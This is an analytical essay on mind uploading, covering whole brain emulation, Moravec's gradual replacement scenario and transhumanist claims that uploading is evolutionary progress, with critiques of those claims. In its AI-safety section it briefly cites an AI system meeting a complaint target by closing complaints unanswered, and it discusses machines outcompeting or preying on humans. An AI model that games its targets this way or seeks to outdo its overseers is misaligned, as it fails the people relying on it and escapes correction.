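# Mind uploading as evolutionary progress: the transhumanist case and the AI-safety objections

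## What mind uploading is, and the ideas it rests on

Mind uploading is the proposed transfer of a person's mind from a brain to a computer. The usual proposal relies on whole brain emulation, which means building a computer model of a particular brain that is detailed enough to behave as that brain would. Writers on the subject call the resulting mind an upload. The term applies whether or not the upload is the same person whose brain was scanned. Nobody has uploaded a human being, and many neuroscientists think current technology cannot do it.

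The idea is older than the electronic computer. In 1929 the scientist J. D. Bernal imagined people exchanging their brain cells for synthetic ones without any break in consciousness, and science fiction writers later used the idea often. Today its main defenders are transhumanists, who hold that people may and should use technology to go beyond the limits of human biology. Some of them describe uploading as the next stage of evolution, and as a gain for humanity rather than its end. Researchers who study the dangers of advanced AI have raised objections. Many of them would welcome uploading in principle but object to the way it would be reached, the order of events or the lack of safeguards.

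### Scan, model, run

The best-known technical plan for mind uploading is Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), a roadmap they wrote after a workshop of neuroscientists, engineers and futurists in Oxford. Much has changed since, and Carboncopies, an organisation that promotes the research, has a group working on a revised edition. The three steps in the original are still the best introduction.

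Uploading would begin with a scan, in which technicians preserve a brain by freezing or chemical treatment, cut it into pieces small enough to handle, and image every piece. The thinnest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres across, less than a thousandth of the width of a human hair, and the workshop's consensus was that the scanner would need to resolve blocks of 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres. Besides a map of the neurons and their connections (a connectome), the model needs the strength and chemistry of each connection, and it remains unclear how much of that can be inferred from shape alone.

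Software then turns the images into a model. It corrects distortions, traces each fibre from one slice to the next, finds the synapses (the junctions where neurons signal to one another), sorts the cells into types and estimates how each one responds to its inputs. The finished model is a very large list of parts, with rules for how each part changes from moment to moment.

Finally, a computer runs the model, and the model needs a body. People cut off from sensation and movement show mental deficits within days, so a human emulation could not last long without them. Sandberg and Bostrom describe two remedies. One is a simulated body in a virtual world, where a program converts the brain's motor signals into movements and sends sensations back. The other is a robot body that the emulation controls, with the computer housed elsewhere if convenient.

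The word "emulation" has an exact sense here. Take a system with an internal state *x*, which changes under inputs *I* by a rule *f* and produces outputs *O* by a rule *g*:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

A second system, with its own rules *F* and *G*, simulates the first if it starts from nearly the same state, receives the same inputs and gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the first only if *F* = *f* as well, allowing for a relabelling of the states. A printed multiplication table and a pocket calculator both give 56 for seven times eight, but the table does not go through the calculator's steps. No brain model could meet the strict definition, because brains are probably chaotic and tiny differences between the model and the brain would grow until the two diverged. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a softer standard: the model's errors must stay below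 the brain's own noise, so that the emulation does something the original might well have done.

On this account, researchers could copy a brain without understanding how it produces thought, much as a clerk can copy a document in a language he cannot read. It would be enough to know the brain's parts and the local rules they follow. Sandberg and Bostrom present this as a hypothesis and add that researchers would still need some understanding of brain function to know which data matter and whether the copy works.

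The plan also depends on what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, which means that there is some level between the atom and the whole brain below which fine detail stops affecting what happens above. Computers have such a level, so one machine can reproduce another's logic without simulating the currents in its chips, but turbulent fluids don't. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that whole brain emulation will fail if brains turn out to be like turbulent fluids in this respect. In an informal poll, most of the workshop's participants placed the level somewhere between networks of firing neurons and the chemistry inside small compartments of each cell.

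The roadmap defines levels of success, from a parts list up to an emulation recognisably like one individual's brain, with most of that person's memories and skills. At three higher levels, the emulation can fill a person's social role, has conscious experience of the same kind, and counts as a continuation of the same person. Sandberg and Bostrom left these three largely unexamined, and most of the philosophical dispute over uploading concerns the last two.

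### Two routes out of the brain

In destructive uploading, the scan would take the brain apart, either just after death or once the tissue was frozen. Sandberg and Bostrom concentrate on this route because it is technically the simplest. Scanning a living brain is harder, partly because the tissue moves. By their figures, each heartbeat in cats shifts it by 110 to 266 micrometres, thousands of times the size of the detail the scanner has to record. Magnetic resonance imaging, the only non-invasive method that looked possible to them, cannot resolve anything smaller than about 7.7 micrometres in living tissue, because the water in it moves.

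A destructive scan would capture the brain's structure but not its ongoing activity, so the upload would probably have no memory of the period just before the scan. Sandberg and Bostrom do not think this would threaten personal identity. They point to people who nearly drowned in cold water and recovered as themselves after their brain activity had stopped for a time.

The other route is gradual replacement, in which artificial parts take over from a living brain piece by piece. The most famous version comes from the roboticist Hans Moravec's book *Mind Children* (1988), and he retold it in *After Life* (1989).

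The patient lies awake in an operating room, with only the skull numbed, next to a computer that could run a human mind but has no program yet. A robot surgeon opens the skull and rests a hand fitted with microscopic instruments on the surface of the brain. The hand scans the top few millimetres, recording their chemistry and the pulses that pass between neurons. From these measurements and general knowledge of how brains work, the surgeon writes a program that models this layer. The program receives the same inputs as the living tissue, and the surgeon adjusts it until its outputs match the tissue's almost perfectly.

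The patient then gets a button. While it is pressed, electrodes in the hand override the tissue and send the program's signals to the rest of the brain; releasing it returns control to the tissue. Once the patient is satisfied that the two feel the same, the surgeon makes the program's connection permanent, and the hand cuts away the layer of cells, which no longer affects anything. The hand moves deeper and repeats the process layer by layer until the skull is empty. The patient, who has not lost consciousness or even a train of thought, is now running on the computer. The surgeon withdraws the hand, and the abandoned body convulses and dies. After a moment of darkness, the patient opens the eyes of a new, artificial body.

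Pressing the button is a weaker test than it seems. If the program's outputs match those of the tissue, the rest of the brain carries on as before, and the patient will report no difference whether or not some experience has gone missing. The story has still persuaded many readers who would refuse a destructive scan, although both procedures destroy the biological brain. In *Dualism Through Reductionism*, Moravec lets readers treat the procedure as a thought experiment, but he himself calls it a real and highly desirable possibility.

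This route is harder to engineer. The machinery would have to scan living, changing tissue and take over its functions at the same time. Sandberg and Bostrom observe that the same machinery could also scan a brain by taking it apart, so they doubt that the first uploads would come about by the harder route.

Either route turns the mind into a program, and much of the hope and worry about uploading comes from that. In Moravec's account, the patient can turn up a speed control and think a thousand times faster, travel as a signal between planets, keep a backup in case of accidents, and run as two or more copies at once.

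### The beliefs behind the proposal

More defines transhumanism partly in terms of evolution. In *The Philosophy of Transhumanism*, he repeats his 1990 wording, that transhumanists seek "the continuation and acceleration of the evolution of intelligent life" beyond its human form through science and technology, guided by life-promoting values. Glasses bring weak eyes up to the normal standard, but a transhumanist sees no reason to stop there and would welcome eyes that could also see in the dark. Enhancement is supposed to be the individual's choice. In *The Transhumanist FAQ*, Bostrom (2003) describes a world that respects both those who choose it and those who decline.

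A posthuman is a descendant or successor of humans so changed that it no longer counts as human. An example would be someone who was still in perfect health at the age of four hundred and could learn a new language within an hour. Bostrom warns that the word does not imply that ordinary humans have disappeared. He says posthumans could include heavily modified biological people, enhanced uploads and wholly synthetic AI systems. A faithful upload with no enhancements, which thinks as the person thought and at the same speed, need not be posthuman. Hoping for a "posthuman future" also leaves open whether any human being would live on in it.

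People who expect a computer program to have a mind usually rely on functionalism, the view that mental states are determined by what they do in a system, not by what the system is made of. For a functionalist, pain is whatever state injury tends to cause and that leads to wincing, distress and a wish for it to stop. On this view, a state in a machine with all the same causes and effects would also be pain.

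Substrate independence is the further claim that the same mind could run on different physical materials, just as a game of chess can begin on a wooden board and finish on a screen. On the functionalist view, a mind must exist in some physical medium, but the medium need not be biological. More makes this point in the version of his essay printed in *The Transhumanist Reader* (More and Vita-More, 2013), replying to critics who accuse transhumanists of bringing back the idea of a soul separate from the body. Some theories that deny that the mind is physical would also allow an emulation to have a mind, so functionalism is not the only way to support substrate independence.

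These beliefs matter less to the engineering than to claims about consciousness. According to Sandberg and Bostrom, building an emulation that talked, worked and joked exactly like a particular woman would require no strong metaphysical assumption. Such an assumption is needed to claim that the emulation feels anything. A person can therefore expect whole brain emulation to work and still doubt that it would upload a mind.

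### What people confuse with uploading

Brain implants are the existing technology closest to mind uploading. A cochlear implant turns sound into electrical signals for the auditory nerve, and other devices let paralysed people move a cursor by intending to move it. These devices carry information into or out of the brain, which still does the thinking. The first step of a gradual replacement might look much like an implant operation, but the new part would do the work of the tissue it replaced, and the surgeon would continue until no brain tissue remained.

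A chatbot trained on a dead person's messages learns which words the person tended to produce. It has no access to the brain that produced them, so it is at best a simulation in the sense above. The McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* collects views from brain researchers at MIT. One contributor, the doctoral student Catherine Liang, thinks a model could one day imitate someone's memories, personality and behaviour well enough to serve as a "digital descendant". She treats whole brain emulation as a separate possibility.

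Better records might not close the gap. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that a lifetime recording of everything a person sees, hears and does would take less than 2 × 10¹⁴ bits, and a folder of old messages holds far less. A brain has at least 10¹⁴ synaptic strengths. Although the two numbers are similar, each strength also has to be assigned to the right pair of neurons, out of some 10²² possible pairs, and a recording of a life would not determine which pair is right. Jeffrey Brown, another of the McGovern Institute contributors, fears that people will give up their health or their agency for a digital model that is not really them.

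"Merging with AI" is harder to define, because people use the term for anything from heavy reliance on a phone to full uploading. In its most specific sense, a person connects to outside software and stores more and more of their memory and thinking there, until the original brain is no longer essential. Sandberg and Bostrom don't call this brain emulation, because it doesn't copy a brain. They class it as a route to a posthuman state and consider its feasibility too ill-defined to judge. When somebody recommends merging, it helps to ask what happens to the brain and whether the software models it or only works alongside it.

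### AI safety, and the two meanings of "evolutionary progress"

AI safety, as it bears on uploading, is the study of how advanced AI, or minds run as software, could cause a catastrophe and how to prevent one. Much of the field works on alignment, which means making an AI system's aims and behavior fit what people intend or value. For example, an AI system told to reduce a company's number of open complaints might close them all unanswered, meeting the target without resolving any complaints. The damage in this case is small, but the same mistake in a system able to outwit its owners might be impossible to undo.

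Uploads belong in the field of AI safety because they would share some of the properties that make advanced AI worrying, such as speed and ease of copying, even though their motives would start out human. They could also be victims, because whoever controls the computer controls everything that happens to the person on it.

Transhumanists do not generally claim that technology must turn out well. Max More describes progress as possible and desirable but not inevitable. *The Transhumanist Declaration* (Baily, Sandberg and colleagues, 1998), which the organisation Humanity+ adopted in revised form in 2009, acknowledges that "not all change is progress" and that some realistic futures would destroy most or all of what people value.

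The phrase "evolutionary progress" combines two questions. The first is whether the change would happen and spread, which depends on whether anyone could make uploads, whether people would choose to become them, and whether uploads would come to outnumber or outcompete people with biological brains. The second is whether the change would be good for those who upload, those who do not, and whoever comes after them. Evidence on the first question does not settle the second. Uploads might take over the economy because they work faster and copy themselves easily, yet have worse lives than the people they replaced. Or uploading might benefit everyone who tried it but remain rare because few people could afford it or were willing to be scanned.

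## The argument that uploading is the next stage of evolution

Transhumanists have built up the case for uploading as the next stage of evolution over decades of books, essays and interviews, and they do not all accept the same parts of it. At its strongest, the argument goes like this:

1. A mind is a pattern of information processing.
2. The same pattern can run on a machine.
3. Minds that run on machines would live longer and think faster than biological ones, and people could copy and improve them.
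4. Evolution has tended towards greater intelligence, and technology continues that tendency.
5. Whatever continues the tendency is better than what came before it.
6. So uploading is progress.

Premises 1 and 2 briefly state functionalism and substrate independence. The longer life in premise 3 depends on personal identity as well as engineering, because the person who is scanned lives longer only if the mind on the machine is the same person. Premise 4 combines a claim about the past with a forecast. Premise 5 is the only general claim about value, and a reader could accept the first four premises and still think uploading would be a catastrophe.

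If a longer life and faster thought are good for the people who have them, premises 1 to 3 already give those people a reason to upload, without any appeal to the history of life on Earth. This shorter argument supports only the weaker conclusion that uploading would be good for those who wanted it, not that it is a stage humanity ought to pass through. Much of the disagreement among the best-known advocates is about whether they need the longer, evolutionary argument.

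### Moravec's mind children

Moravec gives the classic version of premise 4. In his account, evolution first worked through genes, and took some three billion years of trial and error to find the roughly one billion well-chosen bits of information in the DNA that builds a human being. Nervous systems that could learn were faster, because an animal could try new behaviour within its own lifetime, whereas genes need a new body for every experiment. Imitation and language then spread one animal's discoveries to others, and foresight let people drop a bad plan before acting on it. Moravec thinks industrial societies now rediscover in years techniques that took biology millions of years to develop. Once machines can think as well as people, he expects culture to continue without bodies built by genes, and each generation of machines to design a cleverer one.

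These machines are the "mind children" of Moravec's title, heirs to human culture but not to human genes. To estimate when they might arrive, he started with the retina, the best-understood part of the nervous system. It sends about a million signals to the brain, each carrying a result about ten times a second, and computer vision programs needed at least 100 instructions for each result. That comes to 10⁶ × 10 × 100, or a billion instructions per second. The brain has about 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina and 100,000 times its volume, so Moravec multiplied by 10,000 as a compromise and got 10¹³ instructions per second for a whole brain. Computing had been getting a thousand times cheaper every twenty years. At that rate, a supercomputer would match the brain around 2010 and a personal computer around 2030.

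Moravec introduces uploading late in his argument, and for a different reason. He finds it disappointing that people might gain very long lives and then spend them "staring stupidly at our ultra-intelligent machines". He rejects genetic engineering as a solution because an engineered superhuman would still have neurons that switch fewer than a thousand times a second, and a body of protein, which is stable only in a narrow range of temperatures. He calls such a being a second-rate kind of robot, which only "human chauvinists" would prefer. Moving the brain into a robot body wouldn't help much either, since the brain's limited intelligence would move with it, so the remaining option is to move the mind out of the brain.

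In Moravec's version, the next stage of evolution is the thinking machine, and uploading is how existing people can take part. The trend he describes would continue even if every human refused to upload. Premises 4 and 5 support intelligent successors of any origin, and they become an argument for uploading only when combined with a personal wish to be among those successors.

Moravec wants a process that gives a person the advantages of machines "without loss of personal identity", but it is doubtful that this identity would last long. In his account, someone thinking a thousand times faster would have hours to respond to a falling cup and would soon be bored, so an early change would be to reduce the capacity for boredom. A month would feel like most of a century, so memory would have to grow. People would swap skills and memories, and would find it hard to resist replacing their own talents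 with better ones from elsewhere. In the long run, Moravec writes, a person would mostly remember other people's experiences, and individual minds would be temporary combinations, much as an animal is a temporary combination of its species' genes. He expects the memories of dolphins, elephants and whales to join the mixture. He presents all this as a gain, and perhaps it is one, but the "you and I, personally" for whom he proposed uploading would no longer exist as distinct people. He also admits that uploads would be outcompeted, which would probably shorten their time even further.

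### Kurzweil's accelerating returns

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who works on AI at Google, bases his case on what he calls the law of accelerating returns. In *The Singularity is Near* (2005), he described it as evolution's inherent tendency to speed up, with technology continuing the process. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he argues that each advance in an information technology makes the next one easier to design, so computing gets exponentially cheaper. By his figures, the computing power that a dollar buys doubles about every sixteen months. At that rate, it would grow about 11,600-fold in eighteen years, close to the 11,200-fold gain he reports since the earlier book. He traces the trend back at least to the 1880s, long before the transistor, and expects new technologies to continue it when transistors can shrink no further.

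Kurzweil places the trend in a history of the universe with six epochs. In the first, physics and chemistry produced atoms and then molecules that could hold complex information. The second brought life, which stores information in DNA, and the third brought animals with brains. In the fourth, humans began storing information outside their heads, on papyrus and later on hard drives. He predicts that people will merge with their digital technology in the fifth, and that in the sixth, intelligence will spread through the universe and turn ordinary matter into computers.

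Kurzweil expects AI to pass a demanding version of the Turing test by 2029, meaning that a judge exchanging text messages with it could not tell it from a human. That would begin the fifth epoch. In the 2030s, he predicts, people will connect the outer layers of their brains to computers in the cloud. In la Repubblica's interview *Today everyone talks about AI* (2024), he said that microscopic robots would travel through the bloodstream and link individual neurons to artificial ones elsewhere. He expects this to expand human intelligence millions of times over by about 2045, a transformation he calls the Singularity. Asked why he had kept the dates 2029 and 2045 for so long, he replied that the biotechnology and nanotechnology needed to make the connection would mature in between.

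Uploading is a smaller part of this plan than many readers assume. Live Forever Club's *The Singularity Is Nearer*, a page of key points from the 2024 book, includes Kurzweil's prediction that in the early 2040s tiny robots will enter a living person's brain and copy the data behind their memories and personality. A reviewer in Business Standard gives the same date for uploading a whole brain. By then the merger would be well under way. He expects the artificial part of a mind to have thousands of times the capacity of the biological part, so the brain would contribute less than a thousandth of the total. The copy is partly a backup against accident or disease.

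This order of events lets Kurzweil answer a fear that Moravec only softens. When the interviewer from la Repubblica asked about AI overtaking humanity, he said, "It won't be an overtaking." He argued that people are building AI to extend their brains, just as they once built tools to extend their muscles. Nautilus' *Ray Kurzweil Still Lives in Utopia* (2024) quotes him making the same point about the 2040s and 2050s, when he expects that the AIs will be part of us, so whatever they do, we will be doing it. That is true only if the enlarged system still counts as the person and the human part still influences what it does.

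Kurzweil's figures support premise 4 less than they appear to. He compares the growth of the brain, about one cubic inch every 100,000 years, with the sixteen-month doubling in computing per dollar, but the first is a volume of tissue and the second is a price, and neither measures intelligence. Cheap computing hasn't produced uploads either. In a 1993 debate with the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, Kurzweil put the requirement for beginning to emulate human intelligence at about 10¹⁴ calculations per second. The fastest supercomputer of 2023 ran at about 10¹⁸, which is 10,000 times his figure and roughly 100,000 times Moravec's. Both men were estimating the hardware that a human-level mind would need, but uploading also requires getting a particular mind out of a particular brain, and a faster computer solves only part of that problem.

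He has also become more guarded, at least in places, about where the trend leads. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) describes him as treating the law of accelerating returns as proof that the Singularity is inevitable. In the 2024 book, he writes that life will be profoundly better by 2045 if people meet the scientific, ethical and political challenges, and that human survival is in question if they fail. This makes premise 5 hard to attribute to him in its pure form. He defends the value of the change mostly by appealing to health, wealth and longer life, and he calls biological life suboptimal because random processes and natural selection produced it. Given this low opinion of evolution's results, he can hardly recommend uploading on the ground that evolution was heading that way.

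### More, Rothblatt and the right to choose

Max More uses evolutionary language in his definition of transhumanism, but his ethics don't depend on it. In *A Letter to Mother Nature* (1999), he thanks nature for what it has made of human beings, complains that it did a poor job in many respects, and proposes a list of amendments, starting with an end to ageing and death. The letter is a joke, but More uses it to make the serious point that nature's record is no guide to what people should do, and that they may revise what it produced.

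The principle behind this is morphological freedom, the right to change one's own body or leave it as it is. Sandberg, who co-wrote the emulation roadmap, defended it in a 2001 essay as an extension of the right to one's own body. He treats it as a negative right, meaning that nobody may forbid or impose the change, but nobody has to pay for it. The original *Transhumanist Declaration* claimed that people who wish to extend their mental and physical capacities have a moral right to do so. The revised version favours wide personal choice about enhancement and mentions life extension and cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them). It doesn't mention uploading, though uploading would fit under the "many other possible" technologies at the end of its list.

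Martine Rothblatt, founder of the drug company United Therapeutics, applies the idea to digital minds. In *Virtually Human* (2014) she describes a "mindfile", a large store of a person's messages, pictures, recorded memories and answers to questions. Software would infer the person's personality from the file and run it as a conscious "mindclone". She regards the mindclone and the biological original as one person in two forms, argues that mindclones should have legal rights, and hopes they will make death optional. Unlike whole brain emulation, her method does not scan the brain, so it would not recover the original's wiring. She therefore has to hold that memories and character traits make up the person, and that the wiring matters only as one way of producing them.

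This version depends on premises 1 to 3 but not on a cosmic trend. It would make sense even to someone who believed that evolution had no direction, or that only a few thousand people would ever upload. Even the first three premises matter less here than they do for Moravec, because a person may have the right to take a gamble that others think is hopeless, as patients do when they volunteer for a risky operation.

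However, a right to upload doesn't make uploading a good idea, so the argument establishes at most that others should not interfere. It also covers only the person who chooses to upload. If the upload is a new person, that person never agreed to exist as software, and the original's consent can't replace theirs. A right over one's own body also doesn't obviously include a right to make a thousand copies of oneself, who would compete with other people for work and votes.

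### Altman, Musk and the fear of falling behind

In his 2017 blog post *The Merge*, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, argues that a merge between people and machines is "probably our best-case scenario". He expects superhuman AI to arrive unless humanity destroys itself first, and he thinks two species will have conflict if both want to be dominant and only one can be. He argues that merging would create "one team" whose members care about everyone else, and that without it humans could end up as "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system.

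Elon Musk had used the same image in 2014, when he wrote that he hoped humans were not just the boot loader for digital superintelligence. Two years later he helped found Neuralink, which makes brain implants, and by 2017 he was telling audiences that people would need to merge with machines to avoid becoming irrelevant. He sees bandwidth as the main obstacle, because people can take in a picture at a glance but send out information only as fast as they can talk or type.

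Neither man has to believe that evolution has a goal. Their argument depends on a forecast about technology and on merging being better than the alternative, even if both would be worse than the present. It also doesn't require uploading. An implant in a living brain might be enough, in which case the argument could hold even if premises 1 and 2 were both false. Altman still likes the more extreme option. *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun* (Torres, 2026) quotes him telling *The New Yorker* in 2016 that "the full-on-crazy version" was uploading our brains to the cloud, and that he would love it. Torres, a philosopher and critic of transhumanism, adds that Altman has signed up with the company Nectome to have his brain uploaded after his death.

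The argument is weakest in its use of the word "merge". Altman says it could mean electrodes in the brain or just a close friendship with a chatbot. He thinks the process has already begun, because phones control what people do, social media feeds control how they feel and search engines control what they think. But only a very deep merger, not a friendship, would turn two rival species into one. His examples of the merge so far also describe people losing control of their attention, and he says he was extremely addicted to the internet himself until he made an effort to stop. If merging starts this way, it seems a poor way to keep humans in charge.

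Altman's argument also assumes that everyone merges. If only some people do, there will again be two groups that both want to be dominant, one much more capable than the other. Torres expects a rich elite to merge and everyone else to lose out, and attributes this prediction to Altman. That is unfair to Altman, who hoped for a single team and called for worldwide coordination. But he did not explain how all of humanity would join the team, which is necessary to avoid the conflict.

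On 1 May 2026 Altman wrote that OpenAI wants to build tools that augment people, "not entities to replace them". Torres treats this as a public reassurance at odds with the 2017 post, but Altman opposed replacement then too. The post, however, described AI as a potential rival with wants of its own, which people must merge with or lose to. If AI remains a tool, it will not compete with people for control of the planet, and this reason for merging disappears. But if the post was right, OpenAI's intentions would not settle the matter, because Altman expected superhuman AI to arrive whatever any one company wanted.

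Hyperdimensional's newsletter essay *Humanity's Next Leap*, which cites Altman's post, also takes up the argument. It says it is hard to see how humans will keep their collective grasp on the world without new technology, including a faster fusion of "man and machine", and suggests that this may be the next stage of human evolution.

This version is hard to reconcile with the right to choose one's own form. More and Rothblatt would leave people free to refuse, but Kurzweil, as Torres quotes him, says that if you choose not to upgrade, "you won't be around for very long to influence the debate". Nobody would force the refusers, but a choice between uploading and irrelevance is much less free than the choice the *Transhumanist Declaration* defends.

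### Enthusiasts who would keep their bodies

Some people who want radical enhancement don't want to be uploaded. The investor Peter Thiel, who has funded research on ageing and complained that technology changes human life too little, said in 2025 that he would rather keep his body. People might prefer this because they doubt that the program would be them, which amounts to rejecting premise 3's promise of a longer life. But someone could accept premises 1 to 3 and still value having a body, just as a person might refuse to swap a childhood home for a larger house.

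Kurzweil says that people who balk at putting computers in their brains once thought they would never use a smartphone either, and now they never leave home without one. This may be right as a prediction, but it is weaker as an argument that they would be better off, because people also adopt things they later regret. Altman's trouble with the internet is an example. Cutting a brain into slices also can't be undone, whereas a phone can be switched off.

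More's position is compatible with Thiel's. More denies that transhumanists hate the body and says they typically want to choose its form and be able to live in different bodies. On that view, a healthy biological body that never aged would be as good a transhumanist outcome as a simulated one, though Moravec would still call the biological body second-rate.

### Three meanings of "evolution"

Advocates of uploading use "evolution" for at least three different processes. In natural selection, organisms differ in heritable ways, and variants that leave more offspring become more common. Nobody plans the result, and success means only leaving descendants. In cultural change, people learn from one another, so a technique can spread through a population without any change in their genes. In deliberate self-design, people decide what they or their descendants should be like and then build it,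 and success means getting what the designer wanted.

Moravec covers all three in his opening paragraph. He begins with Darwinian evolution, calls learning "a faster kind of evolution", then describes cultural evolution, the "machine evolution" of the industrial age, and finally descendants who design their own offspring. Each step is reasonable by itself, and calling them all evolution makes them look like one accelerating process. But he also says that culture will break free of its "limiting Darwinian roots". If that happens, the last process replaces the first, and the record of natural selection gives little reason to expect the replacement to continue in the same direction.

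Altman shifts from self-design to biological lineage within a few lines. He writes that "We will be the first species ever to design our own descendants", then warns that humans may fade into a branch of the evolutionary tree. Kurzweil uses "evolution" most broadly. His first epoch is about atoms and molecules, which formed long before anything could reproduce or learn, so evolution for him must mean something like the growth of organised information. That could include uploads, but it could equally include AI systems with no human past, and Google co-founder Larry Page has reportedly called digital life in general the next step in cosmic evolution.

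The shifts in the meaning of "evolution" matter most between premises 4 and 5. Natural selection gives the trend its long history and makes it seem inevitable, but it has no goals, and its only measure of "better" is leaving more descendants. People who redesign themselves do have goals, and can call the result an improvement if it meets them. But then those goals have to justify the result, and three billion years of earlier history adds no support. Premise 5 sounds plausible when "evolution" combines the long history of natural selection with the goals of self-design.

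Uploading fits the biological meaning of evolution particularly badly. It happens to individuals, while natural selection changes populations over generations, and an upload has no genes to pass on. A woman who put off having children in order to upload, and then never had any, would have failed by the standard of natural selection, even if she went on thinking for a million years.

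## Whether evolution shows what is better

Unlike the shorter case, the evolutionary case for uploading depends on the claims that evolution has tended towards greater intelligence (premise 4) and that whatever continues this tendency is better than what came before it (premise 5). Premise 4 is partly true, but premise 5 is false, and more evidence for premise 4 would not make premise 5 true.

### Selection without a goal

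Natural selection favours traits that suit present circumstances, not future ones. Thick fur helps a fox in the Arctic but would harm one in the desert. Organs also take energy to grow and maintain, so an animal that no longer needs one may do better without it.

*Sacculina*, a barnacle that lives on crabs, is an extreme case. Its larva has jointed legs and swims, like the larva of any other barnacle. When a female larva settles on a crab, she sheds her legs and shell and injects a small clump of cells into the crab's body. The cells grow into a network of roots that absorbs the crab's nutrients. The adult has no limbs, gut or eyes, though its distant ancestors had all of them. The lineage has become less complex by any measure, yet it has been very successful at leaving descendants.

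A defender of premise 4 can correctly reply that the maximum complexity of organisms has still risen. Life began with single cells, and the most complex organisms alive today are far more complex than anything that existed three billion years ago. But this rise could have happened even if evolution had no bias towards complexity.

Suppose that 1,024 lineages start at level 0, the simplest level at which life is possible. In each round, every lineage has an even chance of moving up or down one level, except that a lineage at level 0 stays there instead of moving down. After ten rounds, one lineage on average will have reached level 10. The most common level will still be 0, with about 252 lineages. The highest level reached keeps rising because there is a minimum level but no maximum, even though lineages above level 0 are as likely to move down as up. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould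 popularised this explanation in the 1990s and pointed out that bacteria still dominate life on Earth.

Selection, and not only chance, sometimes favours intelligence. Predators and prey can push each other towards sharper senses and quicker learning, and considerable intelligence has evolved separately in apes, crows and octopuses. The intelligence of the smartest animals has also risen over time, but this doesn't show that evolution generally increases intelligence, and it gives little reason to expect a further rise. Moravec and Kurzweil base their forecasts on the falling price of computing, which would be equally strong or weak evidence if animals had never evolved brains.

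Kurzweil instead says that evolution increases "order", which he defines as "information that fits a purpose". More order usually, but not always, means more complexity. *On the road to immortality* (2011), a New York Review of Books essay on Kurzweil's work, objects that Darwin's theory has no place for purpose. It takes the purpose in Kurzweil's definition to be the one he ascribes to the universe, moving towards greater intelligence and knowledge. If so, the argument is circular, because it counts evolution as progress for increasing order while defining order as whatever serves progress. If the purpose is only survival, *Sacculina*'s genes fit it about as well as human genes do.

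A process can have a direction without having a goal, as a river does. The reviewer therefore goes too far when he writes that because evolution has no goal, it cannot be a process of development from simpler to more complex forms. But a process without a goal can't give anyone a reason to help it along.

### From a trend to a value

Natural selection produces a trend toward antibiotic resistance, and that trend is bad. Suppose a patient carries ten million bacteria, ten of which resist a drug. A course of the drug kills all but one in a million of the others, leaving about ten ordinary bacteria and the ten resistant ones, so the resistant share rises from one in a million to a half. If the survivors grow back to ten million and the doctor repeats the course, about five ordinary bacteria will be left among five million resistant ones, and the patient may die. Anyone who understood natural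 selection could have predicted this, but it doesn't follow that the resistant strain is an improvement or that doctors should help it spread.

A defender of premise 5 will answer that growing resistance is not growing intelligence. That is fair, but it gives up the premise. If some evolutionary trends are good and others bad, something else must make the good ones good. The defender presumably thinks that intelligence is valuable, in which case it would be just as valuable if evolution had steadily reduced it. Philosophers usually trace this point to David Hume, who complained in 1740 that writers move from statements about what is to statements about what ought to be without explaining the step.

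Like evolution, intelligence is not a reliable measure of what is better. A gang that trained cleverer fraudsters every year would increase the amount of intelligence in the world. Whether more intelligence is an improvement depends on what those who have it do with it and what their lives are like.

Another version of the argument is that the change is inevitable, so people might as well welcome it. The political scientist Charles Rubin answered this in *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature*, published in The New Atlantis in spring 2003. He writes that humanity, like an individual, will not last forever, but that nothing in evolutionary theory obliges anyone to commit suicide. He calls Moravec, Kurzweil and like-minded writers "extinctionists" because they both predict and recommend the end of biological humanity. Unusually for a critic, he makes little of the technical difficulties.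 He says nobody knows the limits of future science, so he asks instead whether the promised future would be good.

Rubin also uses evolutionary reasoning against the extinctionists, and argues that if humans and machines will compete, a species that cared about its own survival would resist, as people do in Samuel Butler's Victorian novel *Erewhon* by destroying most of their machines. Moravec expects our mind children to treat us as parents, but Rubin thinks "prey" would be at least as natural a word for a defeated competitor, because human morality suits beings with a human nature, which the machines would lack.

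Rubin also questions whether people can judge such a future at all. A lemur-like ancestor of ours could not have imagined a good human life, and would be terrified in a city. He thinks the machines would differ from us much more than we differ from that ancestor. To make the machines' world attractive, its advocates have to describe it in terms of things humans want, such as freedom from disease and death. But humans want those things because they have bodies that fail, and the machines would not have such bodies.

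This is a good reason to distrust any confident description of a posthuman world, whether as a paradise or a hell, so Rubin needs further arguments to call the whole project a "dangerous delusion". The lemur example also suggests a reply he doesn't consider, which is that few people think it would have been better if our ancestors had stayed as they were, even though none of those ancestors would have enjoyed modern life.

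The label "extinctionist" fits Moravec better than Kurzweil. Rubin quotes Moravec as admitting that the main benefit of transferring a mind is to "temporarily coddle the sensibility and sentimentality of individual humans". Kurzweil, by contrast, means to reassure people when he insists that the enlarged minds of the future will still be us.

### Standards that ignore whose life it is

Without the appeal to evolution, advocates of uploading have to explain why it would be a gain. One kind of answer is impersonal. On this view, uploading would be a gain if it increased the amount of happiness, knowledge or intelligence that exists, regardless of who has it.

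Even people who agree to count only happiness may disagree about uploading. Suppose eight billion people, each with a life worth 6 units of happiness, are replaced by a hundred billion uploads, each with a life worth 1 unit. People who want the largest total must call this progress, because the total rises from 48 billion units to 100 billion, while those who care about the average must call it much worse, because the average falls from 6 units to 1. Neither measure counts the loss of the original eight billion people as bad in itself.

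Kurzweil prefers to measure progress by knowledge. He thinks the purpose of human life is to create and appreciate more of it, and that the essence of being human is the ability to go beyond our limits. The reviewer in The New York Review of Books asks which limits. Nietzsche thought that a morality of compassion held human development back. A follower of Nietzsche could call removing compassion self-transcendence, and Kurzweil's definition would not rule this out. To rule it out, Kurzweil would need a fuller account of what is good for human beings. The reviewer thinks any plausible account would have to include the weaknesses that compassion responds to.

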